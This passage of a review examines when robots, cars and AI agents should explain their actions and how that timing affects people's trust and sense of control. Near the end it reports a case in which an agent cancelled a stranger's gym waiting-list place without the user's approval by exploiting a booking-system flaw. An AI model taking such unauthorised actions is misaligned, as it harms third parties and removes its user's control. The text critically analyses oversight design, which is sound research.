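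Riders' pupils widened more when the car stayed silent about the pedestrian and the roadworks. The researchers take this as a sign that riders still responded to what they saw, but it could also mean that riders were wondering whether the car would stop. The study did not measure situation awareness or sense of control, and riders could not change what the car did.

### When a message is worth the interruption

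The two main experiments tested different situations, which explains why more speech improved the ratings of Kirmayr's assistant while less speech made Hamid's car less disruptive. Kirmayr's drivers had asked for something and had no other way to find out how it was going, whereas Hamid's riders had asked for nothing and some of them could see the event through the windscreen. Hamid and colleagues make the same point when they write that step reports help with processing that people can't easily observe.

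What the person is doing also matters. Kirmayr's participants used their eyes and hands to keep a car in its lane, which left them free to listen, while two of Hamid's three activities involved a phone. In interviews, some of Kirmayr's participants wanted fewer reports during a podcast or a conversation. A fair comparison would give the same step reports to people who are driving, listening to a podcast or watching a film.

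Neither experiment shows how much awareness people lose when the assistant says less. People notice an interruption immediately but may not notice a loss of awareness, so their ratings capture the interruption much better. An assistant tuned to such ratings could therefore become too quiet. To measure the loss, researchers would have to ask SAGAT questions both after events the assistant reported and after events it didn't.

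A delayed message can also reduce the rider's actual control. Hamid's riders had no decision to make about the blocked drop-off point, so hearing about it 20 seconds later didn't harm them. A real passenger might want to get out at the next corner instead, but a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 20 seconds and could pass the corner before the message arrives.

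## Robots and classifiers that misbehave or fail

The cars in the Michigan and virtual-reality experiments did little that their passengers would object to. A robot that chooses its own behaviour will sometimes do something its user dislikes, and it may be able to predict this. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, Stange and Kopp (2021) tested whether such a robot should explain itself before or after acting. People who heard the explanation beforehand felt less in control and trusted the robot less, although they were also less uncertain about what would happen next. Stange and Kopp had expected the early explanation to work better.

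In this section, "before" and "after" refer to a single behaviour of the robot unless the text names something else.

### A robot that announces something unwelcome

The study built on an earlier experiment by the same two Bielefeld University researchers, which Stange and Kopp (2023) summarise in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*. The researchers showed 97 people six videos of surprising robot behaviour, each with a spoken explanation. The explanations made every behaviour easier to understand, except the one that people already understood best. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours seem significantly more desirable, but had no significant effect on the desirable ones. Explanations therefore seemed most useful when a robot did something people disliked.

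In their 2021 study, Stange and Kopp used videos from the same set and varied when the robot, a wheeled humanoid called Pepper, explained an undesirable behaviour. Participants took part online. Stange and Kopp had registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient test afterwards. Contrary to their prediction, their main finding was that people rated the behaviour as less desirable when the robot explained it beforehand.

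The results on control, uncertainty, trust and people's willingness to have further contact with the robot are weaker evidence because they come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to in advance. Researchers who compare two groups on many measures are likely to find some differences by chance, so someone needs to repeat the comparison of control before designers rely on it. In her dissertation, *Tell Me Why (and What)! Self-Explanations for Autonomous Social Robot Behavior*, Stange (2022) calls the negative effects of explaining first surprising and takes them as a sign that the right moment to explain depends on the social situation.

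Stange and Kopp's finding could be reconciled with the Stanford experiments, in which drivers felt more in control when a voice told them why the car was about to brake. The Stanford group compared an early alert with silence, whereas Stange and Kopp compared an early explanation with a late one. The behaviour also differed. Most drivers want their car to brake for an obstacle, while Pepper did something people would rather it had not done. Both results could hold if any explanation strengthens the sense of control and a late one does so more when the behaviour is unwelcome. The Bielefeld study therefore does not show that a robot should do unpleasant things without warning.

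### Why would a warning weaken the sense of control?

In an invented example, a home robot rolls up to a woman who is reading and starts a conversation. In one version, it first says, "I am going to interrupt you because I need some company." In the other, it interrupts her and then gives the same reason.

The warning may make her feel powerless. For a few seconds she knows what is coming and would like to prevent it, but the robot gives her no way to. She can read the warning and decide in time, but $T_{\text{act}}$ in the condition for a useful lead time is infinite because there is no command to give. If the robot interrupts her without warning, she never has those seconds. Participants in the experiment were in a similar position, since they were watching a video and could not object to anything in it.

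The warning may also make the behaviour look deliberate, because a robot that announces an interruption has evidently thought about it and gone ahead anyway. A robot that explains only afterwards might have misjudged the moment, and its reason can sound like an apology. *REX* (2024), a study of robots that repair their own failures, found something similar. When the robot explained the reasoning behind a repair, users could see the repair as deliberate instead of as another malfunction, and they reported more trust and satisfaction than users who heard only what type of conflict had occurred. Looking deliberate helped that robot because it was trying to do what the user had asked, but it would probably harm a robot that is about to do something the user dislikes.

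The ratings may simply reflect the order of events. People hear the robot's reason just before giving their ratings when it explains afterwards, whereas the behaviour itself is the last thing they see when it explains beforehand.

The reported results can rule out the alternative explanation that people missed or misunderstood the warning, because they felt less uncertain about what would happen next. The results also count against the prediction that Du and colleagues drew from uncertainty reduction theory, since trust was lower even though Pepper's early explanation reduced uncertainty.

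The results cannot separate the three accounts. The loss of control seems to fit the first best, and the lower trust seems to fit the second. But a robot that acts on its own intentions also seems harder to control, and someone who feels powerless may well trust the robot less. Each account predicts something different for experiments that nobody appears to have run:

| Account | If people could refuse after the warning | Other result to expect |
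|---|---|---|
| The warning makes powerlessness plain | They would feel at least as much in control as with a late explanation | No loss of control when the behaviour is welcome |
| The behaviour looks deliberate | Being able to refuse would not by itself restore trust | People rate the behaviour as more intentional when the robot announces it |
| The late reason is fresher in memory | Little would change | The difference shrinks if people give their ratings an hour later |

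The most useful experiment would compare the two timings with and without a working veto, so that some people who hear the warning can stop the robot and others cannot. The approval request in the Michigan car gave people such a veto, but that experiment did not ask them to rate their control. AI agents with stop and undo functions would also be good for testing this.

Until then, the safest design is to pair a warning about an unwelcome action with a way to refuse or postpone it. If the robot cannot offer that choice, for instance because it must reach its charger before the battery dies, a designer should not assume that a warning will make the user feel more in control. In their 2023 overview, Stange and Kopp suggest that a robot could time its explanations to suit the user's preferences and the behaviour, such as whether it is noisy, disturbs someone or happens for the first time.

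### Robots that see a failure coming

A failure differs from a behaviour the robot has chosen because a person who hears about it early may be able to help. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared a robot that explains a failure after it happens with one that predicts the failure and explains it beforehand.

LeMasurier and colleagues used a robot with an arm and a camera, which had to drive to a bin, pick up a screw and place it in a tray of gearbox parts. It ran on a behaviour tree, a program that divides a task into goals, steps and actions. When an action fails, a behaviour tree identifies which one failed but not why. The researchers therefore added "assumption checkers", which monitor the conditions the robot's plan relies on, such as whether the camera picture is up to date or a screw is still where the robot detected it. If a condition no longer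 holds, the robot can give the cause before it attempts the action that would fail.

An experimenter caused three different failures. He or she left the bin empty, moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or put the tray out of reach. The robot then spoke in one of three ways:

- The basic version came after the failure: "I could not complete my task."
- The reactive version also came after the failure and named the failed step and action, for example that it could not pick up the screw because it was not able to detect one.
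- The proactive version came before the failed action and named the violated condition, for example that the bin was empty, so it would not be able to pick up the screw.

The 186 participants, recruited online, each watched three videos, so that everyone saw each kind of failure and each kind of message once. After each video, they rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7 and chose the cause of the failure from a list.

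| Measure | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| The robot explained at an appropriate time | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| It should have explained sooner | 4.71 | 4.91 | 3.74 |
| The explanation helped me understand the failure | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
| Confidence in the chosen cause | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |

The proactive robot did significantly better than the reactive one on every measure in the table. When participants chose a favourite at the end, 127 picked the proactive explanation, 49 the reactive one and 7 the basic one. (The other three wanted a mixture or better grammar.)

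The proactive message was more informative as well as earlier, so these results support explaining early less strongly than they appear to. It gave the cause, while the reactive message gave only a symptom. Among people who heard the reactive message, 52 per cent thought the robot had failed to detect screws in the bin, which was in fact empty. That is a natural conclusion when a robot reports that it could not detect a screw. Only 27 per cent of those who heard the proactive message made this mistake.

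| Share who chose the right cause | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Even the ratings of timing depended partly on content. The basic and reactive messages came at the same point, but participants rated the timing of the reactive one as significantly more appropriate (4.35 against 3.76, p = .005). LeMasurier and colleagues suggest that people may expect a message with little detail to arrive faster. One participant complained that the basic robot stood still for "quite a while" and then explained nothing. Participants' answers about whether the robot should have spoken sooner are better evidence about timing, because they did not differ significantly between the basic and reactive messages but clearly differed for the proactive one.

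To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers would have to give both robots the same information. One would announce, "The bin is empty, so I will not be able to pick up a screw," and the other would report afterwards, "The bin was empty, so I could not pick up a screw." Participants would probably understand both equally well, but only the first would let a worker refill the bin before the robot wasted an attempt.

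The experiment also shows that an explanation can make people feel much better informed while only slightly improving their understanding. Across the three failures, 39 per cent of people named the right cause after the basic message and 45 per cent after the reactive one, calculated from the published shares. The average rating for how much the message helped them understand the failure rose from 2.4 to 4.9, and they were more confident in their answers. The proactive message raised the ratings too, and it increased the share of right answers to 73 per cent. A study that only asked people whether the explanation helped would have overrated the reactive robot.

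LeMasurier and colleagues did not measure sense of control, and participants had no actual control because they were watching videos. In a real workshop, a worker who knew the cause of a failure would know what to do. If the robot cannot pick up a screw because the bin is too far away, she should move the bin, but that won't help if something is blocking the camera.

That practical use probably explains why an early explanation worked better for this robot than for Pepper. LeMasurier's robot told the worker about an unintended and unwelcome problem before attempting an action that would probably fail. Pepper announced an action that people disliked and then did it. The studies differ in too many other ways, including the wording of their explanations, to prove this, but they don't conflict.

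All the predicted failures in the videos were real. Outside the laboratory, a checker will sometimes raise a false alarm, and a worker who has walked over three times only to find the bin full may ignore the fourth message. The robot could reduce false alarms by checking again before it speaks, and its search for screws allowed up to three attempts, but every check uses up lead time. Several participants noticed a delay in the proactive robot's message, and one found it reasonable for a robot to try to solve a problem itself before reporting it.

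### Does an explanation make supervisors look away?

People who understand what a robot is meant to do may decide they can watch it less. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) tested this in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*. Sixty people supervised a toy robot called Cozmo as it drove across a map beside them, while they also played Snake, a computer game in which the player steers a growing snake into food and away from walls. They could not pause the game, and they had to press a button whenever the robot entered a particular kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space.

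Before each run, half of the participants heard only the instruction to press the button if Cozmo hit the comets. The other half also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets". The experiment compared this explanation, given before the whole task, with no explanation, so it cannot show whether a later explanation would have worked differently.

Each person watched three runs of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot made a mistake early in one run, late in another and not at all in the third. The researchers counted key presses and lost games in the 10 seconds before and after each moment when a mistake could occur. They treated faster, more successful play as a sign that the person was paying less attention to the robot and therefore trusted it more.

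On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games. On the third, the two groups played about equally well. The change across maps was statistically significant for key presses (F = 3.16, p = .045) and for lost games (F = 4.37, p = .014), but the differences on the individual maps were not. A caption in the paper describes the difference in key presses on the first two maps as significant, but the text does not. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps offset a robot's novelty and that the benefit fades once people have seen it work.

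The maps always came in the same order, so the fading could also be due to the third map, whose streets may have been easier to monitor than the comets of the second. Key presses are an indirect measure of attention, and a camera that recorded where people looked would have been more convincing.

More important for supervision, people who had heard the explanation did not take longer to report the robot's mistakes. Participants in both groups were generally fast and accurate. If the explanation drew their attention to the game, the experiment did not detect any harm to their monitoring. But each run lasted only a minute and included at most one mistake, and the squares were easy to see. A supervisor who has relaxed because a robot "is programmed to avoid" something might do worse after an hour without incidents.

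The explanation had no overall effect on the questionnaire ratings of trust, though it seemed to change how people behaved and may have changed how they judged mistakes. Those who knew what the robot was supposed to do rated it as malfunctioning significantly more after a run with a mistake than people did after a run without one. Ratings from those who had heard no explanation fell in between. This makes sense, because people who have only heard "press the button if it hits the comets" can't be sure that hitting a comet is a mistake. An explanation before a task can give supervisors a way to recognise failures, as well as a reason to expect fewer.

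Participants had no actual control in this experiment either. When someone pressed the button, a computer beeped and the robot carried on into the square. Rosenthal and Carter did not ask participants how this felt, but their setup would work well for testing the powerlessness account, since a small change would let the button stop the robot for half of the participants.

### Explaining a system that is biased

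Some systems only deliver a judgment, such as a classifier that sorts photographs or job applications into categories. A classifier's failures may be hard to see in any single case. If it treats one group of people worse than another, a user who checks a few results may find nothing wrong.

Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024), in *When to Explain?*, studied how the timing of explanations affects people's views of an AI system. They had 303 participants use a system whose performance was either biased or unbiased, with explanations before its output, after it or both. Early explanations seemed most valuable when the system was biased, and late ones seemed better when it was not. Whether or not the system was biased, people who got both tended to report better trust calibration (trusting a system as much as it deserves). The researchers note a concern that giving both made some of the content redundant.

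A plausible reason for the first result is that people who know how a system works before seeing its output can look for the bias, while people who find out afterwards have already formed an opinion. When the output is fine, an early explanation may only delay it.

Designers cannot turn this finding directly into a rule, because they would have to know whether a system is biased before choosing the timing, and if they knew it was, they should correct the bias or warn people openly. The finding is more useful for systems whose bias nobody has measured yet. For those, explaining at both times seems safer, and the second explanation could be shorter to limit repetition.

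The study measured perceived trust calibration, so participants judged whether they trusted the system appropriately. People can be satisfied with their level of trust and still accept biased results. A count of right and wrong decisions, like the one Mercado and colleagues made for unmanned vehicles, would show whether people who had read an early explanation overruled more of the biased outputs. Chen, Liao and Sundar do not list sense of control among their outcomes.

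The result for the biased system was in the opposite direction from the result for Pepper, although both systems did something objectionable. One possible reason is that users who learn about a classifier's weakness can disregard its output, whereas participants in the Pepper study could only watch. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also measured different things.

### Explaining a mistake when trust is needed again

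A robot that makes a mistake can explain it immediately or wait until a person next decides whether to rely on it. For example, a delivery robot that has gone to the wrong floor could apologise as soon as it detects the error, or wait until someone hands it the next parcel.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot that had already made a mistake led people out of a building in a simulated emergency. It reports that fewer people followed the robot when it tried to repair their trust after the mistake than when it did so "during". That word probably refers to the emergency, when the robot was asking people to follow it again. If so, both attempts came after the mistake, and the more successful one came just before people decided whether to follow. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, also draw on earlier work showing that apologies and promises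 can repair trust if they are well timed.

A reason given just before a person has to decide is fresh in her mind and clearly relevant. She may have forgotten an apology made an hour earlier, or it may have drawn her attention to a mistake she would have overlooked. But good timing can't always repair trust. *When Robots Say No* also discusses a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations, which found mixed results and no strategy that completely restored people's belief in a robot's integrity. Some of the robots also made their next mistake so soon that people had little time to regain trust.

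Regaining trust isn't always a good outcome either. Nayyar and Wagner note that in emergencies people tend to rely on a robot even when it has performed poorly before. Someone in a burning building who follows an unreliable robot because it has just apologised may be worse off than someone who heads for the exit sign. These experiments measure how persuasive an explanation is by counting how many people follow the robot. A supervisor would also need to learn from the explanation whether the fault still exists.

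### When people want a robot to explain itself

Survey results are simpler than the experimental ones. In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (2021), Han, Phillips and Yanco showed 366 people a video in which someone asked a robot for a cup just out of its reach. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked and pointed at it, in each case with or without shaking its head. Participants agreed that the robot should explain its behaviour, whichever version they saw. They wanted a short summary on the spot and the chance to ask a few follow-up questions.

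Looking and pointing therefore did not replace words, even when the robot's gestures were meant to show that it could not reach the cup. The survey concerned a robot that could not do what someone had asked, so "on the spot" means during the failed task. The survey does not show that people would want a warning before a behaviour they dislike, which is where the early explanation did badly.

*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* covers a wider range of situations. In this pre-registered study, 186 people watched 16 videos of seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and things the robot was unable to do. They then said whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The study can show when people most want an explanation, but not whether they would have preferred it earlier, because participants judged only communication after the event.

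A robot could avoid the problem by explaining itself only when someone asks. Stange and Kopp built a version of Pepper that did this. It chose its behaviour based on internal needs and events such as a person entering the room, and it stored the reasons for each choice so that it could answer questions later. In their 2023 overview, they report that participants hesitated to ask for explanations even though the researchers had told them to. They also report that the robot could at first explain only its current behaviour, but people needed answers about its past behaviour too. A robot that waits for questions may therefore leave most of its behaviour unexplained, and it can't warn people about actions they don't know are coming.

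## Decisions whose effects appear only later

A supervisor sometimes makes her decisions long before a system acts on them. A doctor might tell a hospital program in the morning which kinds of patients should get the last beds, and the program might apply her instructions to someone who arrives that night. She will not assess that patient herself, so her control depends on whether the program does what she meant. Researchers in the Netherlands have studied how much control people feel they have in this position and whether explanations can increase that feeling.

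### Meaningful human control

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on meaningful human control, the requirement that people remain able to direct what an autonomous system does and take responsibility for it. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be accountable for a machine's war crimes. It has no agreed definition, but the paper describes two influential ones. A NATO research group requires that people can make informed choices in time to bring about effects they want or prevent ones they don't. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the system responds to people's moral reasons and that its actions can be traced to someone with a proper moral understanding of them.

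Neither definition includes a feeling of control. A doctor could meet both and still feel uneasy, or feel in charge of a program that does not respond to her. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore treat experienced control as one of three things to measure, along with whether the decisions follow official guidelines and whether they match the person's own moral values. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* that good decisions do not prove control either, because a system might follow the guidelines by coincidence.

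A person can have meaningful control over a system without approving every decision. Instructions given in advance can be enough if the system follows them and the person accepts responsibility for the result.

### Sorting patients with an artificial agent

Van der Waa and colleagues asked seven Dutch health professionals to sort patients in a simulated pandemic. Each patient could go to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited for a decision. The experts first sorted 16 patients alone and then worked with an agent in three ways, always in this order:

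| Design | Who decides | When the expert has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | the expert, after seeing the agent's advice | at each decision |
| Shared work | the agent takes routine patients and leaves moral dilemmas to the expert | at each dilemma, and by taking patients back from the agent |
| Autonomous agent | the agent | only beforehand, in a questionnaire about priorities |

The questionnaire asked whether to favour patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. In the last two designs, the agent combined the answers with the patient's symptoms:

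$$\text{score} = \text{severity} + \text{adjustment}$$

Patients received 1 point for mild symptoms, 2 for average and 3 for severe. Each stated preference added 0.25 points for patients who matched it and subtracted 0.25 for those who did not. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest were sent home.

An expert's answers to the questionnaire could determine which patients went to intensive care. Suppose an expert favoured people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms would score 2 + 1 = 3 and go to intensive care. A 70-year-old retired builder with the same symptoms and no children would score 2 − 1 = 1 and go home. But when two patients with equal scores needed the last bed, the autonomous agent gave it to the first one. The questionnaire had not asked about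 ties, so the expert had no say in some of the hardest cases.

### What the experts said about control

With the advising agent, most experts felt responsible for the patients and said they had enough control, despite the time pressure. But many changed their minds when the agent disagreed with them, because they thought its advice reflected what doctors generally decide. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. The advice actually came from ten non-experts, whom the researchers had asked to sort the same patients without any limit on beds. Experts could therefore feel in control while deferring to people who knew less than they did.

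When the experts shared the work with the agent, all of them valued being able to overrule its division of patients. Most still struggled to keep an overview, because they could no longer use the beds the agent had filled. Their average agreement that they felt responsible for the patients' well-being fell slightly, from about 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5.

All of them found the autonomous agent uncomfortable to work with. They could not overrule it and did not feel responsible for its decisions, even though two noted that it had followed their answers. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude from such comments that people felt in control when they quickly noticed the consequences of their actions, and less so when the consequences appeared much later.

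In every design, the agent offered explanations, such as which of a patient's characteristics had counted most. The experts made little use of them during the task. One complained about working with the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards, they considered the explanations useful.

### Was the delay responsible?

The experiment does not isolate the effect of delay. In the design where the experts' answers took effect later, the experts also lost the power to overrule the agent and had no patients of their own. This design always came last, when they may have been tired. Any of these differences could have weakened their sense of control, and the experts complained about the missing override. None of the eight statements in the control questionnaire mentioned control directly, so the conclusion depends mostly on interviews with seven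 people.

The researchers could have tested delay alone by letting experts make every decision themselves and showing them the consequences either immediately or an hour later. They could also have let the experts override the autonomous agent. If the experts had then felt in control, the lack of an override would explain the original result better than the delay.

Later experiments have the same limitation. Van den Bosch and colleagues used the triage task again, with participants acting as physicians. The agent advised them, took only the patients they assigned to it, or sorted all the patients alone. People felt more engaged, could exercise more control and followed the ethical guidelines more closely in the first two conditions than in the third. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a similar result from 72 people in a simulated firefighting task, where meaningful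 human control was higher with a less autonomous agent. Both results concern how much the agent decides, not how long people wait to see the effects.

The claim about delay also appears in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Summarizing earlier research, Pandeva writes that people had control when they could directly observe the consequences of their decisions and perceived less control when the outcomes were delayed. Pandeva's own experiment, with 40 people, measured trust and satisfaction with explanations, so it does not add evidence about delay.

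### A rescue robot that explains what an earlier choice will lead to

Van der Waa and colleagues suggested that when the effects of control are delayed, an agent could explain what they will be. Zhang (2022) tested this idea in a master's thesis from Delft, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*. Zhang reasoned that people who can't yet see the effects of their instructions have trouble predicting what will happen, which weakens their sense of control. If so, explaining the coming effects should improve both their ability to predict and their sense of control.

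Participants played the leader of a rescue team after a disaster. Before the rescue began, they ranked five characteristics of victims, including age, level of injury and how hard they were to reach. They chose a direction for each, such as younger before older. The robot then compared the available victims on the top characteristic and moved down the ranking until it could single one out. It rescued three victims in each of three rounds. Participants could watch but could not change the ranking or overrule the robot.

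Half of them also saw an explanation that combined two parts:

- A consequential explanation gave the result of the ranking, for example that the robot would rescue victim A because of her level of injury.
- A counterfactual explanation gave the result of a different ranking, for example that the robot would have rescued victim B if the leader had put age above injury.

The explanation came before each rescue but after the ranking, which was the participants' only act of control.

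Zhang chose this combination after asking a firefighter to rank five types of explanation. The firefighter thought it gave the strongest feeling of control, although he ranked it last for ease of understanding. He also said that a team leader needs explanations more during a task than at the end.

The main experiment had 34 participants, 17 in each group, recruited on campus and through personal contacts. After each round, Zhang paused the task and tested their situation awareness with SAGAT questions. At the end, participants rated five statements about their experience of control.

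| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, all levels (0 to 100) | 30.4 | 41.0 | t(32) = 2.29, p = .029 |
| Projection, the level about what happens next (0 to 100) | 26.5 | 40.2 | W = 85.5, p = .036 |
| Experienced control (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.10 | t(32) = 0.17, p = .87 |

Participants with explanations knew more about the situation, especially about what the robot would do next, but they did not feel more in control.

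### How firm is the separation?

The gain in awareness is plausible but uncertain. Zhang tested four awareness scores, and neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The explanations also came close to giving away the answers to some questions, such as whom the robot would rescue next and what it would do if a victim's injury were more serious. Participants had ten extra seconds to check the screen before this last set of questions.

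The result for control does not rule out a modest effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.45 points lower with explanations to 0.41 points higher. Only one of the five statements was directly about control over the system. The others concerned keeping an overview, feeling responsible, being comfortable with the decisions and agreeing with the robot's choices.

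Across all participants, those with better situation awareness reported more control (correlation 0.50). In Zhang's regression, scoring 10 points higher on projection was associated with 0.17 more points of experienced control. If awareness caused that difference, the explanations, which raised projection scores by almost 14 points, should have raised experienced control by about 0.23 points. The experiment was too small to detect such a change reliably. But awareness may not have been the cause. Someone who handles busy screens well could both answer more questions correctly and find it easier to keep an overview. People who often played computer games also reported more control than those who rarely did (3.44 against 2.96).

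The explanations may have failed to raise the sense of control for the same reason that Pepper's warnings may have weakened it: people could predict what the robot would do but not change it. Six participants said they felt too little involved. "During the mission, all I could do was to observe the robot's actions," one said. Information alone can sometimes help, since Schneider's passengers felt more in control when a driverless car communicated with them. The thesis shows that a gain in awareness is not enough evidence of a gain in sense of control.

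Some participants also missed parts of the explanations. The task had been too easy in a small pilot study, so Zhang made the robot faster and added victims, which left less time to read. The explanation was long, and one participant complained that it was too far from the map.

Zhang's experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the delay itself. It had no group whose choices took effect immediately, and the whole session lasted about 25 minutes, so participants never waited long to see the results of their ranking. A doctor whose instructions take effect weeks later may need an explanation just to remember what she decided.

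The explanations might have had more effect if they had come while participants could still change the ranking. Of the 17 people who received them, 13 agreed that the explanations would help with the next ranking, but the experiment did not include one. Zhang mentions the option of explaining straight after the ranking but does not test it. A robot could then show how it would treat a few example victims, so that the leader sees the consequences of her ranking and can correct it before the rescue starts.

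### Drivers who can reach the wheel

A driving study from Delft suggests how much access to the controls can matter. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept a constant speed and helped steer as it overtook slower traffic. In every automated drive, it failed without warning and headed for a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

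Each driver made four drives with each of two systems. With haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver continuously felt and corrected the car's steering. With traded control, the driver gained full control by pushing the wheel firmly enough, and the automation gradually took it back after the driver had eased off for more than a second. Neither system explained itself or asked the driver to take over.

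After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had "sufficient control" over the vehicle. Ratings were higher with shared control, although this comparison was exploratory. In written answers, drivers said they felt more in control when they had continuous access to the wheel and could easily override the system. Abrupt takeovers and steering forces that worked against them had the opposite effect.

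The two Delft studies suggest that being able to intervene may do more for the sense of control than information. Zhang's participants got more information but no way to intervene, and their ratings stayed the same. George's drivers got no explanations but felt more in control with the system that let them steer continuously. The comparison is loose because the tasks and questions differed and steering takes effect at once. George's drivers also got information through the wheel, because they could feel which way the car was steering, and some said that gentle forces helped them understand it. A cleaner experiment would give Zhang's participants explanations, an override, both or neither.

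George and colleagues also compared the ratings with what drivers did. They had predicted that drivers who felt more in control would react faster, steer more smoothly and keep further from a collision. None of the five predictions about sufficient control held. Drivers gave higher ratings when they had reacted more slowly to the failure (p = .014). This was one of 15 relationships tested between ratings and behaviour, so it could be a chance result.

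If the link between feeling in control and reacting late is real, drivers who felt in control may have become complacent. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control had both higher ratings and faster reactions. But their analysis had accounted for the difference between the systems, so complacency could still explain the differences within each one. They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes the driver more aware of her own influence. A driver who swerves at the last moment could then feel more in control than one who moves aside earlier, despite coming closer to hitting the motorcyclist.

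## Computer-use and coding agents that report, pause or can be undone

Unlike the drivers in the Delft simulator, who could take the wheel at any time, an Australian man had no chance to intervene when his AI agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Australia's ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026, but the man, who works in the AI industry, had first described it earlier that year, according to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026).

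A gym member asked an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model work as an agent, to book popular morning classes. Within minutes, the agent reported that it could book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. The user was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, so he asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the place of the person at number one and told the user only afterwards. It wrote that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that he had "moved from #4 to #3 already", as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not put the person back.

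The agent therefore told the user about the cancellation during the errand, but only after making it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), noted the next day that he had not explicitly approved it. The agent's message seems to have been accurate, and he objected to the cancellation, but by then he had no actual control over it. An approval request would have given him that control. He had only asked whether a move was possible, so the agent could have replied that it would have to cancel another member's place, and waited for his answer.

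In this section, "before" and "after" refer to a single action of the agent unless the text names the whole task.

### An agent that pauses for choices

Morae is a browser agent that stops when it is unclear what the user wants. Peng, Li and colleagues (*Morae*, 2025) built it for blind and low-vision people, who can't follow an agent by watching the screen. They first asked four such people to use a simpler agent for a week on their own errands. When one asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several equally cheap bottles without mentioning the others. The researchers later reviewed a selection of the tasks with the participants. In 95 per cent of the ambiguous cases, the participants had not realised there was more than one option.

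Morae works through these stages at each step:

1. It carries out any actions needed to find the options, such as sorting the products by price.
2. It generates questions about the request, such as whether several products fit it or whether a detail is missing, and answers them from what is on the page.
3. If the request is ambiguous, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to make an informed choice, and collects more if it doesn't.
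4. It pauses and presents the options in a form that a screen reader can read aloud.

Morae also plays a sound with each action, such as a click when it presses a button, and another when the action succeeds. Ten blind or low-vision people compared it with OpenAI's agent Operator and with TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Peng and colleagues built Morae on.

| Average | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
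|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the agent's actions (1 to 7) | 6.20 | 4.90 | 3.50 |
| Awareness of the results (1 to 7) | 6.40 | 4.60 | 2.60 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 129 | 87 | 56 |

Participants also gave Morae 6.70 out of 7 for control over their choices, significantly more than they gave the other two. This rating measures their sense of control, but only over choices such as which product to buy. They also had more actual control over those choices, because Morae waited for an answer.

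The awareness ratings measure how well informed participants felt. Peng and colleagues did not test what participants knew, for example by pausing the task to question them, as SAGAT does. The published test statistic for the comparison with Operator (U = 64) also doesn't match its p-value (below .001). With two groups of ten, U = 64 would normally give a p-value of about .3. But the averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so the difference is probably real.

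The cause is harder to identify because Morae had both the pauses and the sounds. Operator also showed its progress as a stream of screenshots, which a screen reader can't read, so part of its disadvantage was poor accessibility. To separate the effects of the pauses and the sounds, the researchers would need to test versions of Morae that each had only one of them.

Participants liked Morae's questions, but the Michigan car seemed less intelligent when it asked permission. This may be because some of the car's questions had obvious answers, while only the user could tell Morae which flavour of water they wanted.

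However, in a test on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, about 40 per cent of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early, and it missed 30 per cent of the points where it should have paused. It succeeded more often than Operator on tasks that needed a pause (66 per cent against 51) but less often on the others (45 per cent against 56).

### How often should an agent ask?

In Apple's 20-user study of computer-use agents, people wanted to see what the agent was doing but approve only actions with real consequences. In Pyae's (2026) survey, *Verification Without Distrust*, 67 per cent of 153 frequent chatbot users said they preferred to approve a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically. Pyae did not specify in the question how many approvals this would take.

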